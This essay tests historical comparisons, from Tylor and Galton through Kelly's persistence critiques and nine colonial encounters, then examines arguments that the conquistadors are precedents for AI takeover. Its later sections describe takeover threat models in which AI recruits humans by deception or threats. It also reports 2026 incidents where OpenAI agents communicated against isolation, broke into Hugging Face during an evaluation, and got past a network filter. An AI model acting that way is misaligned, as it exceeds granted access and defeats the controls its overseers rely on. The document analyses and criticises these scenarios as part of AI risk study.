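In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented to a meeting in London a study of marriage customs among about 350 peoples. He had found that certain customs occurred together more often than chance would suggest. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples were independent cases. If ten tribes had copied a pair of customs from one source, or inherited it from one ancestor, they were closer to one observation than to ten.

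Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. Kirch addresses it by reconstructing the ancestral society, which lets him separate what islanders inherited from what they changed. Chira and colleagues also accounted for it when they tested the continental axis hypothesis, by allowing for related languages and for copying from neighbours.

Diamond's claims about continents have the opposite problem, because the cases are fairly independent but there are very few of them. Suppose only one of four land masses runs east to west, and it also leads in technology. If the leader were chosen at random, this match would occur one time in four. Researchers usually want a coincidence to be rarer than one in twenty before they dismiss chance, and this test would need more than twenty land masses to meet that standard.

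Looking for an explanation after seeing the result makes a false match more likely. If five unrelated traits were each assigned at random to one of the four land masses, the chance that at least one would match the leader is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76 percent. It is also debatable whether only one land mass runs east to west, because mainland Australia is wider than it is tall. If two of the four do, the leader would be one of them half the time by chance.

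The five isolated lands Kremer compared ranked in the same order by area and by technology, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The match is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the ranking doesn't show whether population or useful wild species produced it.

### Kelly's test with artificial noise

Economists can avoid tiny samples by comparing dozens of countries or hundreds of towns, but this brings back a version of Galton's problem. Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) examines how serious the problem is for persistence studies, which link a present outcome to something that happened in the same places long ago.

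Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so rich and poor towns cluster into broad regions. An unrelated medieval custom would also be common in some broad regions and rare in others. The rich regions will often overlap by chance with those where the custom was common, or with those where it was rare. A regression that treats every town as an independent case then counts the same coincidence many times.

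Kelly demonstrated this with simulated data. He scattered 200 points over a square and gave each point two values from unrelated patterns of spatial noise, in which nearby points had similar values. He regressed one set of values on the other and checked how often the t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, passed the usual threshold of about 2. With independent points, that should happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. When the similarity between points faded out over a tenth of the square's width, it happened about 20 percent of the time. When the similarity extended over three-tenths of the width, it happened nearly half the time, and keeping the rate at 5 percent would have required a threshold of 5.5.

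He then took the leading result from each of 27 studies in four top economics journals. He replaced the historical variable with noise and counted how often the noise explained the modern outcome better. He also replaced the modern outcome with noise to see whether the historical variable would appear to explain that too. Only about a quarter of the results held up. A study linking medieval pogroms to Nazi votes in German towns did worst on the first test, with noise explaining the votes better than the pogroms did in 53 percent of runs.

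The two best-known papers by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson did well on that test. Noise almost never outperformed settler mortality, and it outperformed early urbanisation in only 3 percent of runs. For the Potosí boundary, random patterns of consumption produced a gap at least as large as the one Dell found in 70 percent of runs. But Kelly did not test Dell's stronger evidence, on children's heights.

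These percentages depend on how far the noise extends across the map. Kelly chose ranges that looked realistic and said there was no correct value. He also warned that a poor result for one regression did not refute the whole paper it came from.

A 2020 version, Kelly's *Understanding Persistence*, applied simple checks for broad geographic trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically shrank by more than half, and most well-known results lost statistical significance. Kelly then developed a new method with the econometrician Timothy Conley. Their 2024 paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which reused the title of an earlier version, examined 30 studies. They removed broad geographic patterns from the data, then grouped the places into a few large blocks, usually four, and treated only the blocks as roughly independent. With four blocks, a t statistic has to reach 3.2 to be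 significant at the 5 percent level.

Only two of the 30 results remained significant. Those for settler mortality, the reversal of fortune and the Potosí boundary all lost significance. Conley and Kelly stress that the effects may still exist but cannot be measured precisely with these data. In two-thirds of the studies, the estimated effect in at least one block had the opposite sign to the overall result.

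The ranking of individual studies also changed between versions. The pogrom study, which had done worst against noise in 2019, was among the four strongest in 2024, while settler mortality fell from near the top to well down the list. So one of these tests alone is not a good reason to accept or reject a particular study. The broader finding, that the original papers overstated their certainty, is more secure because it appears in every version.

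The evidence from settler mortality depends heavily on the contrast between Africa and other regions, so removing broad geographic patterns leaves researchers little variation to study. If disease did shape institutions, the effect would itself be a broad geographic pattern, and this method might remove most of it. But researchers who keep the regional contrast can't separate disease from everything else that differs between the regions.

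In *Persistence*, a 2020 survey, Hans-Joachim Voth questioned such critiques and concluded that persistence is real. His own work was among their targets, because he co-wrote the pogrom study. He agreed that many studies credit the wrong cause or try many tests and report the ones that succeed. In the published version, a chapter with the same title, he also urged economists to consider economic geography before they invoke culture. For example, a port may be rich in two centuries because it has the same good harbour in both.

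### Nine encounters compared

The table brings together the cases from the preceding sections and adds the end of Tasmania's story. Britain settled the island in 1803, and within about thirty years violence and disease had killed most of its Aboriginal people. The government then moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island.

| Encounter | Technological gap | Whom disease hurt most | Newcomers' local allies | Newcomers' need for local labour | Outcome |
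|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1532–72 | Wide | Andeans | Huáscar's supporters | High | Conquest |
| New Guinea, to 1975 | Very wide | Europeans, in the lowlands | Local police and workers | Moderate | Colonial rule, but most land kept |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Wide | Mexica and their neighbours | About 98 percent or more of the besiegers | High | Conquest |
| Hispaniola, from 1492 | Wide | Taíno | Few | High, until enslaved Africans replaced them | Near-extinction |
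| West Africa, to 1880 | Wide at sea, narrower on land | Europeans | Trading partners | High, but mainly overseas | Mostly independent |
| Potosí's draft districts, 1573–1812 | Spain already ruled | Andeans | Leaders who delivered workers | Very high | Survival under forced labour |
| Indian Ocean ports, 1507–15 | Mainly at sea | Portuguese | Some, at Goa and Malacca | Low | Ports taken, most of the interior not |
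| Tasmania, from 1803 | Very wide | Tasmanians | Few | Low | Loss of nearly all people and land |
| Chatham Islands, from 1835 | Muskets against clubs | Moriori | None | High | Slavery and a 94 percent loss |

The Chathams and Tasmania show that invaders don't always need local allies, but the societies attacked there had at most a few thousand people. In Peru and Mexico, a few hundred men attacked states with millions of subjects, and they had local allies both times. The table therefore can't show whether a force that small could have taken such a state alone.

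The Indian Ocean ports show that conquest does not always require an epidemic among the defenders. But no case in the table combines a tiny invading force, a large inland empire and no new disease.

The Chathams, like Hispaniola, show that people can be in danger even while their conquerors need their work. Conquerors could also keep the land after they no longer needed the labour. By 1870 almost all the Māori had gone back to Taranaki, but a colonial court gave Ngāti Mutunga 97.3 percent of the Chathams because the tribe had occupied the islands in 1840.

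The effect of technology is harder to judge. Better ships did not give Europeans control of the West African interior, but every society in the table that faced a wide technological gap on land came under outside rule. The case of New Guinea suggests that such a gap may affect who governs, while disease affects who settles. The New Guinea highlands fit this pattern less well because they had little malaria but still few settlers.

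Galton's question applies to these nine cases too. Spaniards colonised Cuba from Hispaniola and attacked Mexico from Cuba, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Potosí lay inside the empire Pizarro invaded. The four Spanish cases are therefore closer to one or two independent observations. In all four, European weapons and diseases arrived together.

Four causes, each present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Adding one more case could change the pattern. The Mapuche of southern Chile faced the same steel and diseases as the Incas but drove the Spaniards out of most of their territory. If the table included them, a wide gap on land would no longer always end in lasting outside rule.

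## The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Writers on AI risk who cite European conquest usually rely on two or three of these nine encounters. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, uses Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports. He was responding to a common picture of AI takeover, which he described that June in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In this picture, a new AI starts in a laboratory with hardly any money or other resources. To take over, it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require godlike intelligence or technology.

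Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each took control of a large region within a few years, starting with a tiny fraction of its people and wealth.
2. Their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so.
3. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they often fought among themselves.
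4. An AI could have advantages over humans at least as large as theirs.
5. So an AI might take over without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

He himself claims only that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think, and he acknowledges that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

To support the second premise, he asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, so he concludes that the Spaniards had some advantage besides weapons. He guesses that it was cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests.

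The conquest of Peru supports the claim about experience, since Atahualpa had heard nothing of what Spaniards had done to other rulers. Kokotajlo later added the example of Japan, whose government learned from the Dutch that American warships were coming in 1853 and kept its ruler well away from them. But Japan was also fairly united, and the Americans mainly wanted trade. The evidence for cunning in Mexico is weaker, because much of it comes from Cortés's own letters. In Hassig's interpretation, the Tlaxcalans proposed the alliance. The 500 warriors might also have failed because states willing to join strangers from overseas would not have joined a local rival, however skilled.

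Kokotajlo adds that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning. That doesn't follow, because if the invaders' skill explains less of the outcome, luck or divisions among their opponents must explain more, and an AI might not find the same divisions.

### Gaining allies one step at a time

In the talk, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People tend to back whoever they expect others to back, so a newcomer has to look like a better bet than the existing rulers. It doesn't have to beat them all at once, because each victory brings allies for the next fight and some rivals join without fighting.

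Suppose a force of 500 triples every time it succeeds. After five successes it has 121,500 people. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Starting size is therefore a poor guide to final size, but the process can fail at any stage. Cortés came close to failing in 1519, 1520 and 1521.

This describes Mexico much better than the image of 500 men defeating an empire. By the time of the siege, Cortés's side had tens of thousands of soldiers and may well have been the stronger one. So a conqueror doesn't have to start with the most power, but Mexico isn't evidence that one can win without ever gaining it.

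Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to suppress those who don't. He thinks this might require no new physical technology, only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda.

He is puzzled that no local ruler turned the conquistadors' quarrels against them, but some did try. The Spaniards had made Manco Inca their puppet emperor, but he rebelled and later sheltered men from the losing side of a Spanish civil war, who murdered him in the mid-1540s. In Mexico, the men who came with Narváez to arrest Cortés ended up fighting for Cortés. Even Spaniards who were bitter rivals could gain more from a Spanish conquest than from helping to prevent one.

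### The dispute over disease

Several readers objected that the post neglected disease. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, argued that epidemics destroyed the American societies and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He cited Africa, most of which Europeans did not conquer until the late nineteenth century, and Asia, where the Portuguese took ports rather than whole civilisations. If he is right, the lesson for AI is more about engineered pandemics than about small forces with moderate advantages.

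Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He added that even if epidemics had reduced the strength of the American empires by 90 percent, the Spaniards would still have conquered regions 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls much further than its population.

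Kokotajlo then added a caveat to the post that limited its claim to "times of chaos & disruption". Before reading further, he recorded his expectations in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. For example, he was 90 percent confident that Pizarro had planned his strategy around Cortés's experience. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct.

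Recording predictions first was a good precaution, but the books were not ideal for settling this dispute. The main one was William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of both conquests, which relied heavily on Spanish chronicles and long predated most modern research on epidemics and Nahuatl sources. Another was Charles Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited to support the opposite view.

The 90 percent figure was also misleading in this discussion, because it describes losses over a century or more. Mexico's first smallpox epidemic killed a much smaller share, and it struck about a year after the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés. This timing supports Kokotajlo's argument, since disease played no part in forming the alliance that saved the Spaniards. But Barnett better understood how epidemics damage states. A death toll doesn't measure the effect of losing rulers such as Cuitlahuac and Huayna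 Capac at a critical time.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that the Black Death did not let small bands of adventurers take over European states. This is reasonable evidence that an epidemic alone is not enough for conquest, but it is a poor parallel to Mexico because there were no immune invaders in Europe to take advantage of the plague.

Kokotajlo had some reason to drop the caveat as he had worded it, because Mexico was not in chaos when Cortés landed. But his conclusion still needs the condition that the Spaniards could find local factions willing to join them, which he himself told Barnett was what mattered. That condition fits both cases, since the Aztecs had been at war with Tlaxcala for years and the Incas had just fought a civil war.

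### What Albuquerque had achieved by 1513

Of the three conquerors, only Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease, so the argument depends heavily on him. Kokotajlo says that by 1513 Albuquerque had completed a Portuguese plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. In fact, Albuquerque failed to capture Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, and the Portuguese never shut out their competitors.

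In the talk, Kokotajlo also said that these years included several naval victories over the Ottoman Empire. But another commander, Francisco de Almeida, won the most important battle, at Diu in 1509, and the Ottomans were not the main enemy there.

Albuquerque's record is remarkable even after these corrections. But he was a royal governor who received ships and men from Lisbon, so he is a poor example of a private adventurer defeating states. He also never tried to conquer an inland empire.

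### Failed expeditions and reinforcements

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a generation can't be a coincidence, and says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

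He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar third case, and found Albuquerque after a short search. This was a weak test, because Spain and Portugal sent out so many expeditions that a search for either successes or failures was almost certain to find one. The list below is incomplete, but it includes both.

| Attempt | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque, 1511 | Malacca | City taken |
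| Albuquerque, 1513 | Aden | Failed assault |
| Hernández de Córdoba, 1517 | Maya towns in Yucatán | Driven off; he died of his wounds |
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec Empire | Conquest |
| Portuguese ships, 1521–22 | Coast of China | Defeat |
| Montejo, 1527–46 | Yucatán | Two failures, then partial conquest |
| Narváez, 1528 | Florida | Four men reached Mexico years later |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | Inca Empire | Conquest |
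| Mendoza, 1536 | Buenos Aires | Town abandoned |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1537–38 | Muisca of Colombia | Conquest |
| De Soto, 1539–43 | Southeastern North America | No colony; he died there |
| Valdivia, 1550–53 | Mapuche of southern Chile | The Mapuche killed him |

The failures show that small forces did not usually win, but they are consistent with Kokotajlo's narrower claim that such forces sometimes did. The two largest empires in the Americas both fell to the first serious invasion. The Spaniards did best against densely populated farming societies with powerful rulers to capture and local enemies to recruit. They did much worse in Yucatán, where the Maya lived in many small states and no single victory could settle the war.

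Kokotajlo also says that the conquerors more or less finished without support from home. The Spanish crown did send Cortés very little, but most of his men, many of his horses and much of his gunpowder came through Caribbean colonies that Spain had spent a quarter of a century building. He sailed with about 450 men, had lost more than 900 by July 1520 on Hassig's figures, and still had about 900 the following April. At least 1,800 Spaniards must therefore have served under him, four times the number he started with, or about three times on Townsend's lower estimate of his losses. Without the colonies, the expedition would probably have ended in 1520.

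### From possible to likely

Kokotajlo's cases may show that a weaker invader can win, but they don't show how often one does. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns that stories convey risks well but are poor predictions, because most are too specific to be probable and omit most of the causes at work. Forecasters often start instead with a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which they can count outcomes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for catastrophes caused by superhuman AI, while acknowledging that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

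The choice of class can matter more than the counting. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt from s successes in n attempts:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The estimated probability of AI takeover depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases that AI is compared with. The estimate is 75 percent based on invasions of the two great American empires, both of which succeeded, and 36 percent based on the twelve attempts in the table, four of which clearly succeeded. It is close to zero based on technologies that people have invented, since none has ever taken control of its inventors. None of these is a sensible probability of AI takeover, because nobody has shown which class AI belongs to.

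An AI would also have to decide that a takeover was worth attempting. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI faces a harder trade-off. Kokotajlo's argument concerns this harder case, since his conquerors had only moderate advantages and could easily have died. An AI in their position might do better by cooperating, especially if its developers would shut it down after a failed attempt.

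### Later uses of the comparison

Competition could make an AI more willing to gamble. The economist James Miller's *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (around the start of 2024) compares AI systems with rival conquerors. An AI that expects others to overtake it has a reason to act early, even at great risk, because its chances will only get worse. Cortés was in a similar position because he had exceeded his orders, and success was his best defence against arrest. Miller lists the assumptions the comparison needs: alignment fails, several AIs with different interests compete, some of them foresee their own relative decline, and none quickly gains an overwhelming lead. The last assumption matters most, because an AI with such a lead would have no need to hurry.

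A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* drew the opposite lesson from research on war. Social scientists' models rarely predict war as the norm, even between parties with very different strengths and aims, because both sides lose something by fighting and can usually do better by agreeing. But such an agreement may leave the weaker side with very little. Suppose the stronger side would win a war 95 percent of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting. The stronger side then expects 90 percent of the prize from war and the weaker side expects nothing. Any peaceful split that gives the weaker side between nothing and 10 percent is at least as good for both as war. The agreement also works only if the stronger side keeps it, and the Spaniards broke treaties with their Mexican allies once they no longer needed them.

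Miller's longer essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI, matches thirteen risks from superintelligence with historical cases. For the risk of takeover, he cites Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese, along with the colonisation of Australia, the Norman conquest of England and the Bolshevik seizure of power. He also includes Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, five days after the board removed him, because staff and investors depended on him too much for the decision to stand.

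These examples show that the pattern recurs, which is Miller's stated aim. They don't show how common it is, because he doesn't compare them with failures such as Aden or the long period when Europeans could not conquer West Africa. He also says that modest advantages were enough for Cortés, but that a superintelligence would have a far larger one. If the gap is that large, the conquistadors add little to the argument, because few people doubt that an overwhelmingly stronger party could win. Kokotajlo's version is more informative because it concerns moderate advantages.

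The British East India Company is one of Miller's better parallels for AI systems that people adopt as tools. It began as a trading firm and became a government as it acquired tax revenues, soldiers and courts, and there was no single moment when it took over. But the process took far longer than the two years Cortés needed, so it doesn't support the idea of a sudden takeover.

Four years after the dispute over disease, Barnett extended his criticism to comparisons in general in *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024). He accepts that an analogy can help introduce an idea, but objects that people treat analogies as arguments, which suggests they have a specific and credible model of AI even when they don't. One reader replied that analogies make discussion clearer because they expose a speaker's assumptions. That happened to some extent in 2020, when Kokotajlo's comparison led Barnett to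 ask what had caused the conquests. But vivid cases also make errors easy to overlook, and the claim about 1513 remained in Kokotajlo's post after he had revised it twice.

Some critics reject the colonial comparison. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has likened a contest between superintelligent AI and humanity to guns against sticks. One critic objected that disease did most of the harm in the Americas, and that conquerors wanted land and resources, whereas AI has no goals of its own and produces nothing without a prompt. The objection about disease is largely right as an account of the deaths, but less so as an account of the conquest. The objection about goals is weaker, because whoever gives an instruction may not control everything that follows. For example, Velázquez authorised Cortés only to explore, but within months Cortés was marching on Tenochtitlan.

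## Which causes have a counterpart in AI

Velázquez could not stop Cortés once he had sailed, whereas the people who build an AI system can test it before release and switch it off afterwards. That difference does not settle whether the conquests are a useful precedent, because they had several causes, each with its own conditions. Some of those conditions have no counterpart in AI, but others already exist among the people who build and use it.

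### Long separation and the size of the gap

Diamond's explanation starts with societies that developed apart for thousands of years. AI systems have no such separate past, because developers train them mainly on text, images and code that people produced, and run them on chips and electricity that people supply. Geography, Diamond's ultimate cause, therefore has no counterpart in AI. It may still affect which country gets the most chips and electricity, but that is a gap between groups of people, not between people and AI.

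The origin of a gap affects what the weaker side knows and what it can copy. The swords at Cajamarca would have been just as sharp if the Spaniards had bought them from somebody else, but Atahualpa had not heard about the conquest of Mexico, and his smiths could not make steel. By contrast, people have watched AI systems improve for years and use the systems themselves.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace examines the case that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. She says an AI system should be compared with a human rival who has similar AI as a tool. An AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 with an image generator. The Mapuche narrowed their disadvantage in a similar way when they took up the horse.

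Grace accepts that people with tools would still lag where events move quickly. That exception has probably grown since she wrote, because the person can become the slowest part of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in 2026 that human review had become the constraint as Anthropic's Claude models wrote more of the company's code.

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence brings overwhelming power, noting that elephants do not rule gnats and that people with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. These examples are weak evidence about a large gap in intelligence, because elephants have nothing to gain from ruling gnats, and two people 30 IQ points apart still share the same laws, schools and tools. The wide technological gaps in the nine encounters are better evidence.

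How far machines could outperform people depends on the task. No machine can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, but in war and litigation even a small improvement can decide the result.

### Disease

Smallpox helped the Spaniards because it mostly spared them and spread without anyone planning it. AI systems carry no microbes and cannot catch any. Somebody might use AI to do harm on purpose, but that harm, unlike the spread of smallpox, would depend on the aims and skill of a person or a system.

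One-sided vulnerability does have a more general counterpart in AI. Software needs no food or clean water, so some disasters would hurt people but leave machines running. At present, though, AI depends on people more than people depend on it. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and staff, so a disaster that disabled human society would soon disable them too. That would change if robots could run power stations and chip factories by themselves.

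AI systems also have a weakness like the genetic similarity that Francis Black thought had made Native Americans more vulnerable to disease. Copies of one AI model are far more alike than any two people. A trick that makes one copy misbehave will often work on all the others, which also endangers the model's users.

The closest counterpart to a virgin-soil epidemic may be cultural. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies need time to develop "cultural antibodies" against new technologies. People slowly learned to recognise spam and social media addiction, but AI could bring convincing fakes, clever propaganda and artificial romantic partners before they adjust. As with measles, the harm would depend on a lack of earlier exposure. However, nobody has measured this cultural resistance, and false or manipulative text can also mislead AI systems.

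### Numbers and shared learning

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could be dangerous simply because there could be so many of them. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever trained the first system as capable as a human could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

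The estimate is rough, because it assumes a system that does not yet exist and a particular amount of computing to run each copy. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, there would still be several million copies, more than the number of people nearly any company employs. Karnofsky assumes, for this part of his argument, that the copies would want to act together against people.

Grace points out that human success is collective. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The difference comes from what millions of other people discovered and how they cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So a single AI system somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society.

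This does not refute Karnofsky, since hundreds of millions of copies would be on the scale of a society. It is less clear that they would form a separate one. The sea kept mainland inventions out of Tasmania for about 10,000 years, but no such barrier separates people from AI systems. Companies sell what their systems produce, so customers get the inventions and the owners get the money. AI systems would gain power of their own from their numbers only if they could keep their discoveries to themselves or control the proceeds. Grace thinks people might refuse them the rights and positions they would need for that, though she also expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

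Henrich's formula for Tasmania does not apply directly to AI. It gives the smallest number of learners who can maintain a skill as e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β is how hard the skill is to pass on. A computer can copy a model without losing anything, so α/β is zero and the formula gives about 0.56, which means one copy is enough. As long as somebody keeps the file, an AI system cannot lose a skill in the way Tasmanians may have.

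The formula could also exaggerate the benefit of having many copies. It assumes that each learner's luck is independent, but identical copies often try the same thing. Even with full independence, going from 1,000 copies to a million would not quite double the improvement in each round. Speed could matter much more, because if one round took an hour, about 219,000 rounds would fit into a human generation of 25 years.

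Lessons also have to pass between copies through written notes or a later round of training, because most models do not change permanently while people use them. AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, have already used notes to pass on lessons without permission. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files the month before, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

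### Rulers who need workers and rulers who do not

Colonial rulers who needed labour had some reason to keep people alive, while settlers who wanted only land did not. AI could remove that reason by doing the work of a ruler's subjects, making them as dispensable as the Taíno became. This could happen under human rulers as well as under an AI system.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. AI that could do nearly all jobs would remove the first reason. Governments would then resemble rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and depend less on taxing their citizens.

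Rentier states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest administration before it found oil, saved its oil income in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per person.

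Rulers whose income does not depend on workers can neglect their people, but they do not always do so. Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that autocrats in countries such as Oman spent money on their people when they feared revolt. Drago and Laine expect the threat of revolt to stop protecting people under AI, because surveillance and autonomous weapons would make revolts easier to suppress. They therefore put their hopes in democracy and in technology that keeps people economically useful.

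An AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one, whereas an oilfield keeps most of its value when another country drills a well. Competition could pass the gains from AI on to customers, which would do more for people with money to spend than for those who had lost their only income.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any group of owners stays in charge. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to run. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI took over these roles, strikes and refusals would lose their force, and elections might too. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that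 insisted on slow human decisions would lose business to one that did not, and governments would fear falling behind their rivals.

People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. If AI triples output and workers' share falls to 20 percent, workers still receive 60, but owners now receive 240. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case they describe, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

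Early Virginia fits this argument well, because the investors gave a say to the colonists whose work they needed and not to the Powhatan. Pensioners are a reasonable counterexample. Most do no paid work, and rich democracies still spend heavily on them because they vote. But those democracies also need younger people as workers and soldiers. No state has yet been able to do without the work and military service of nearly all its people, so nobody knows whether voting rights would survive if one could.

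In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor, much as critics said Diamond treated the environment. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. Like possibilism in geography, this leaves open how likely people are to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily". Jedlička is right that this is a claim about politics, which trends in technology cannot establish.

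Acemoglu warned in a 2026 article in *Nature* that replacing human labour on a large scale would endanger democracy as well as shared prosperity, according to Ekonomim's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*. He does not think this is inevitable. Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı* reports his estimate that American tax rules give firms a 20 to 25 percent cost advantage for automating a job that a worker could do about as cheaply. He wants governments to tax labour and capital more equally and to fund AI that makes workers more productive.

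Daron Acemoglu's views on AI are consistent with his older theory that institutions follow power, since workers have more power when employers need them. Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated* complains that The Economist brought up the old dispute over settler mortality to discredit those views. The death rates of colonial soldiers have little bearing on how much bargaining power workers would lose, so his most famous estimate, which relies on those rates, also lends his views on AI little support.

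Dependence on labour seems to be the historical cause that applies best to AI, but only once AI and robots can replace most workers, including soldiers and the people who maintain the machines, which they cannot yet do.

### Divided humans and rival developers

Cortés found people who hated the Aztecs enough to help a stranger. Governments and companies today also have rivals they distrust, and AI offers them better software, research and weapons. A government that fears another country more than it fears AI may accept the risk of using AI, as Tlaxcala accepted the risk of helping Cortés. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit people through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later.

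So far, though, AI systems do not bargain for themselves. A government that wants one usually deals with a company, which can withdraw it. The Tlaxcalans dealt with Cortés directly, and his men kept what they won. An AI system would meet the condition more fully if it had its own aims and held money or computers that its owners could not take back. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which AI advisers end up ruling the people they advise, requires something like this.

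AI systems might also be divided among themselves. If systems from different companies wanted different things, people could use one against another, as West African rulers could choose among European buyers. Karnofsky finds this only slightly reassuring, because the systems might prefer to cooperate with each other. The men who came to arrest Cortés joined him instead, but they had the same language and religion as he did and hoped for some of the gold. No one knows whether AI systems have anything comparable in common. Developers train them on much of the same text, which could give them similar aims or only a similar style.

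Rival AI developers partly resemble the kings in Hoffman's model. A rule that raised both rivals' costs equally would reduce their total effort and leave their chances of winning even, but a company that accepted higher costs alone would probably lose. This suggests why a company might welcome a slowdown that binds everyone but refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic continues to develop Claude, and The Decoder reported that it wants the world to have a way to pause AI.

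The competition between AI companies only partly resembles the rivalry between kings. Several AI companies can prosper at once, whereas two kings could not both hold the same province. AI systems might also act against the companies that build them, so every competitor could lose. Hoffman did not need to consider that outcome, because muskets could not act on their own.

### A newcomer that people build and can stop

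Developers can influence what an AI system is like, look for signs of its plans, and rehearse encounters with it, none of which the Incas could do with the Spaniards. Developers choose the system's training, record much of what it writes while it works, and test it in simulated situations. They can also delete a version that goes wrong and start again.

Training AI systems has at least one partial parallel in history. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. This training did not guarantee obedience, and in 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. Unlike AI developers, though, the sultans could not test copies of one soldier in a thousand different crises and then undo the training that had failed.

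Developers can see every number inside a model but cannot reliably use them to predict what it will do, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Grace points out that this makes AI systems untrustworthy employees, which gives people a reason to keep them out of important jobs. But competition gives people a reason to use them in those jobs anyway.

Two incidents in 2026 tested these controls. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, by METR's count. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. It moved to contain them and later paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, another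 OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

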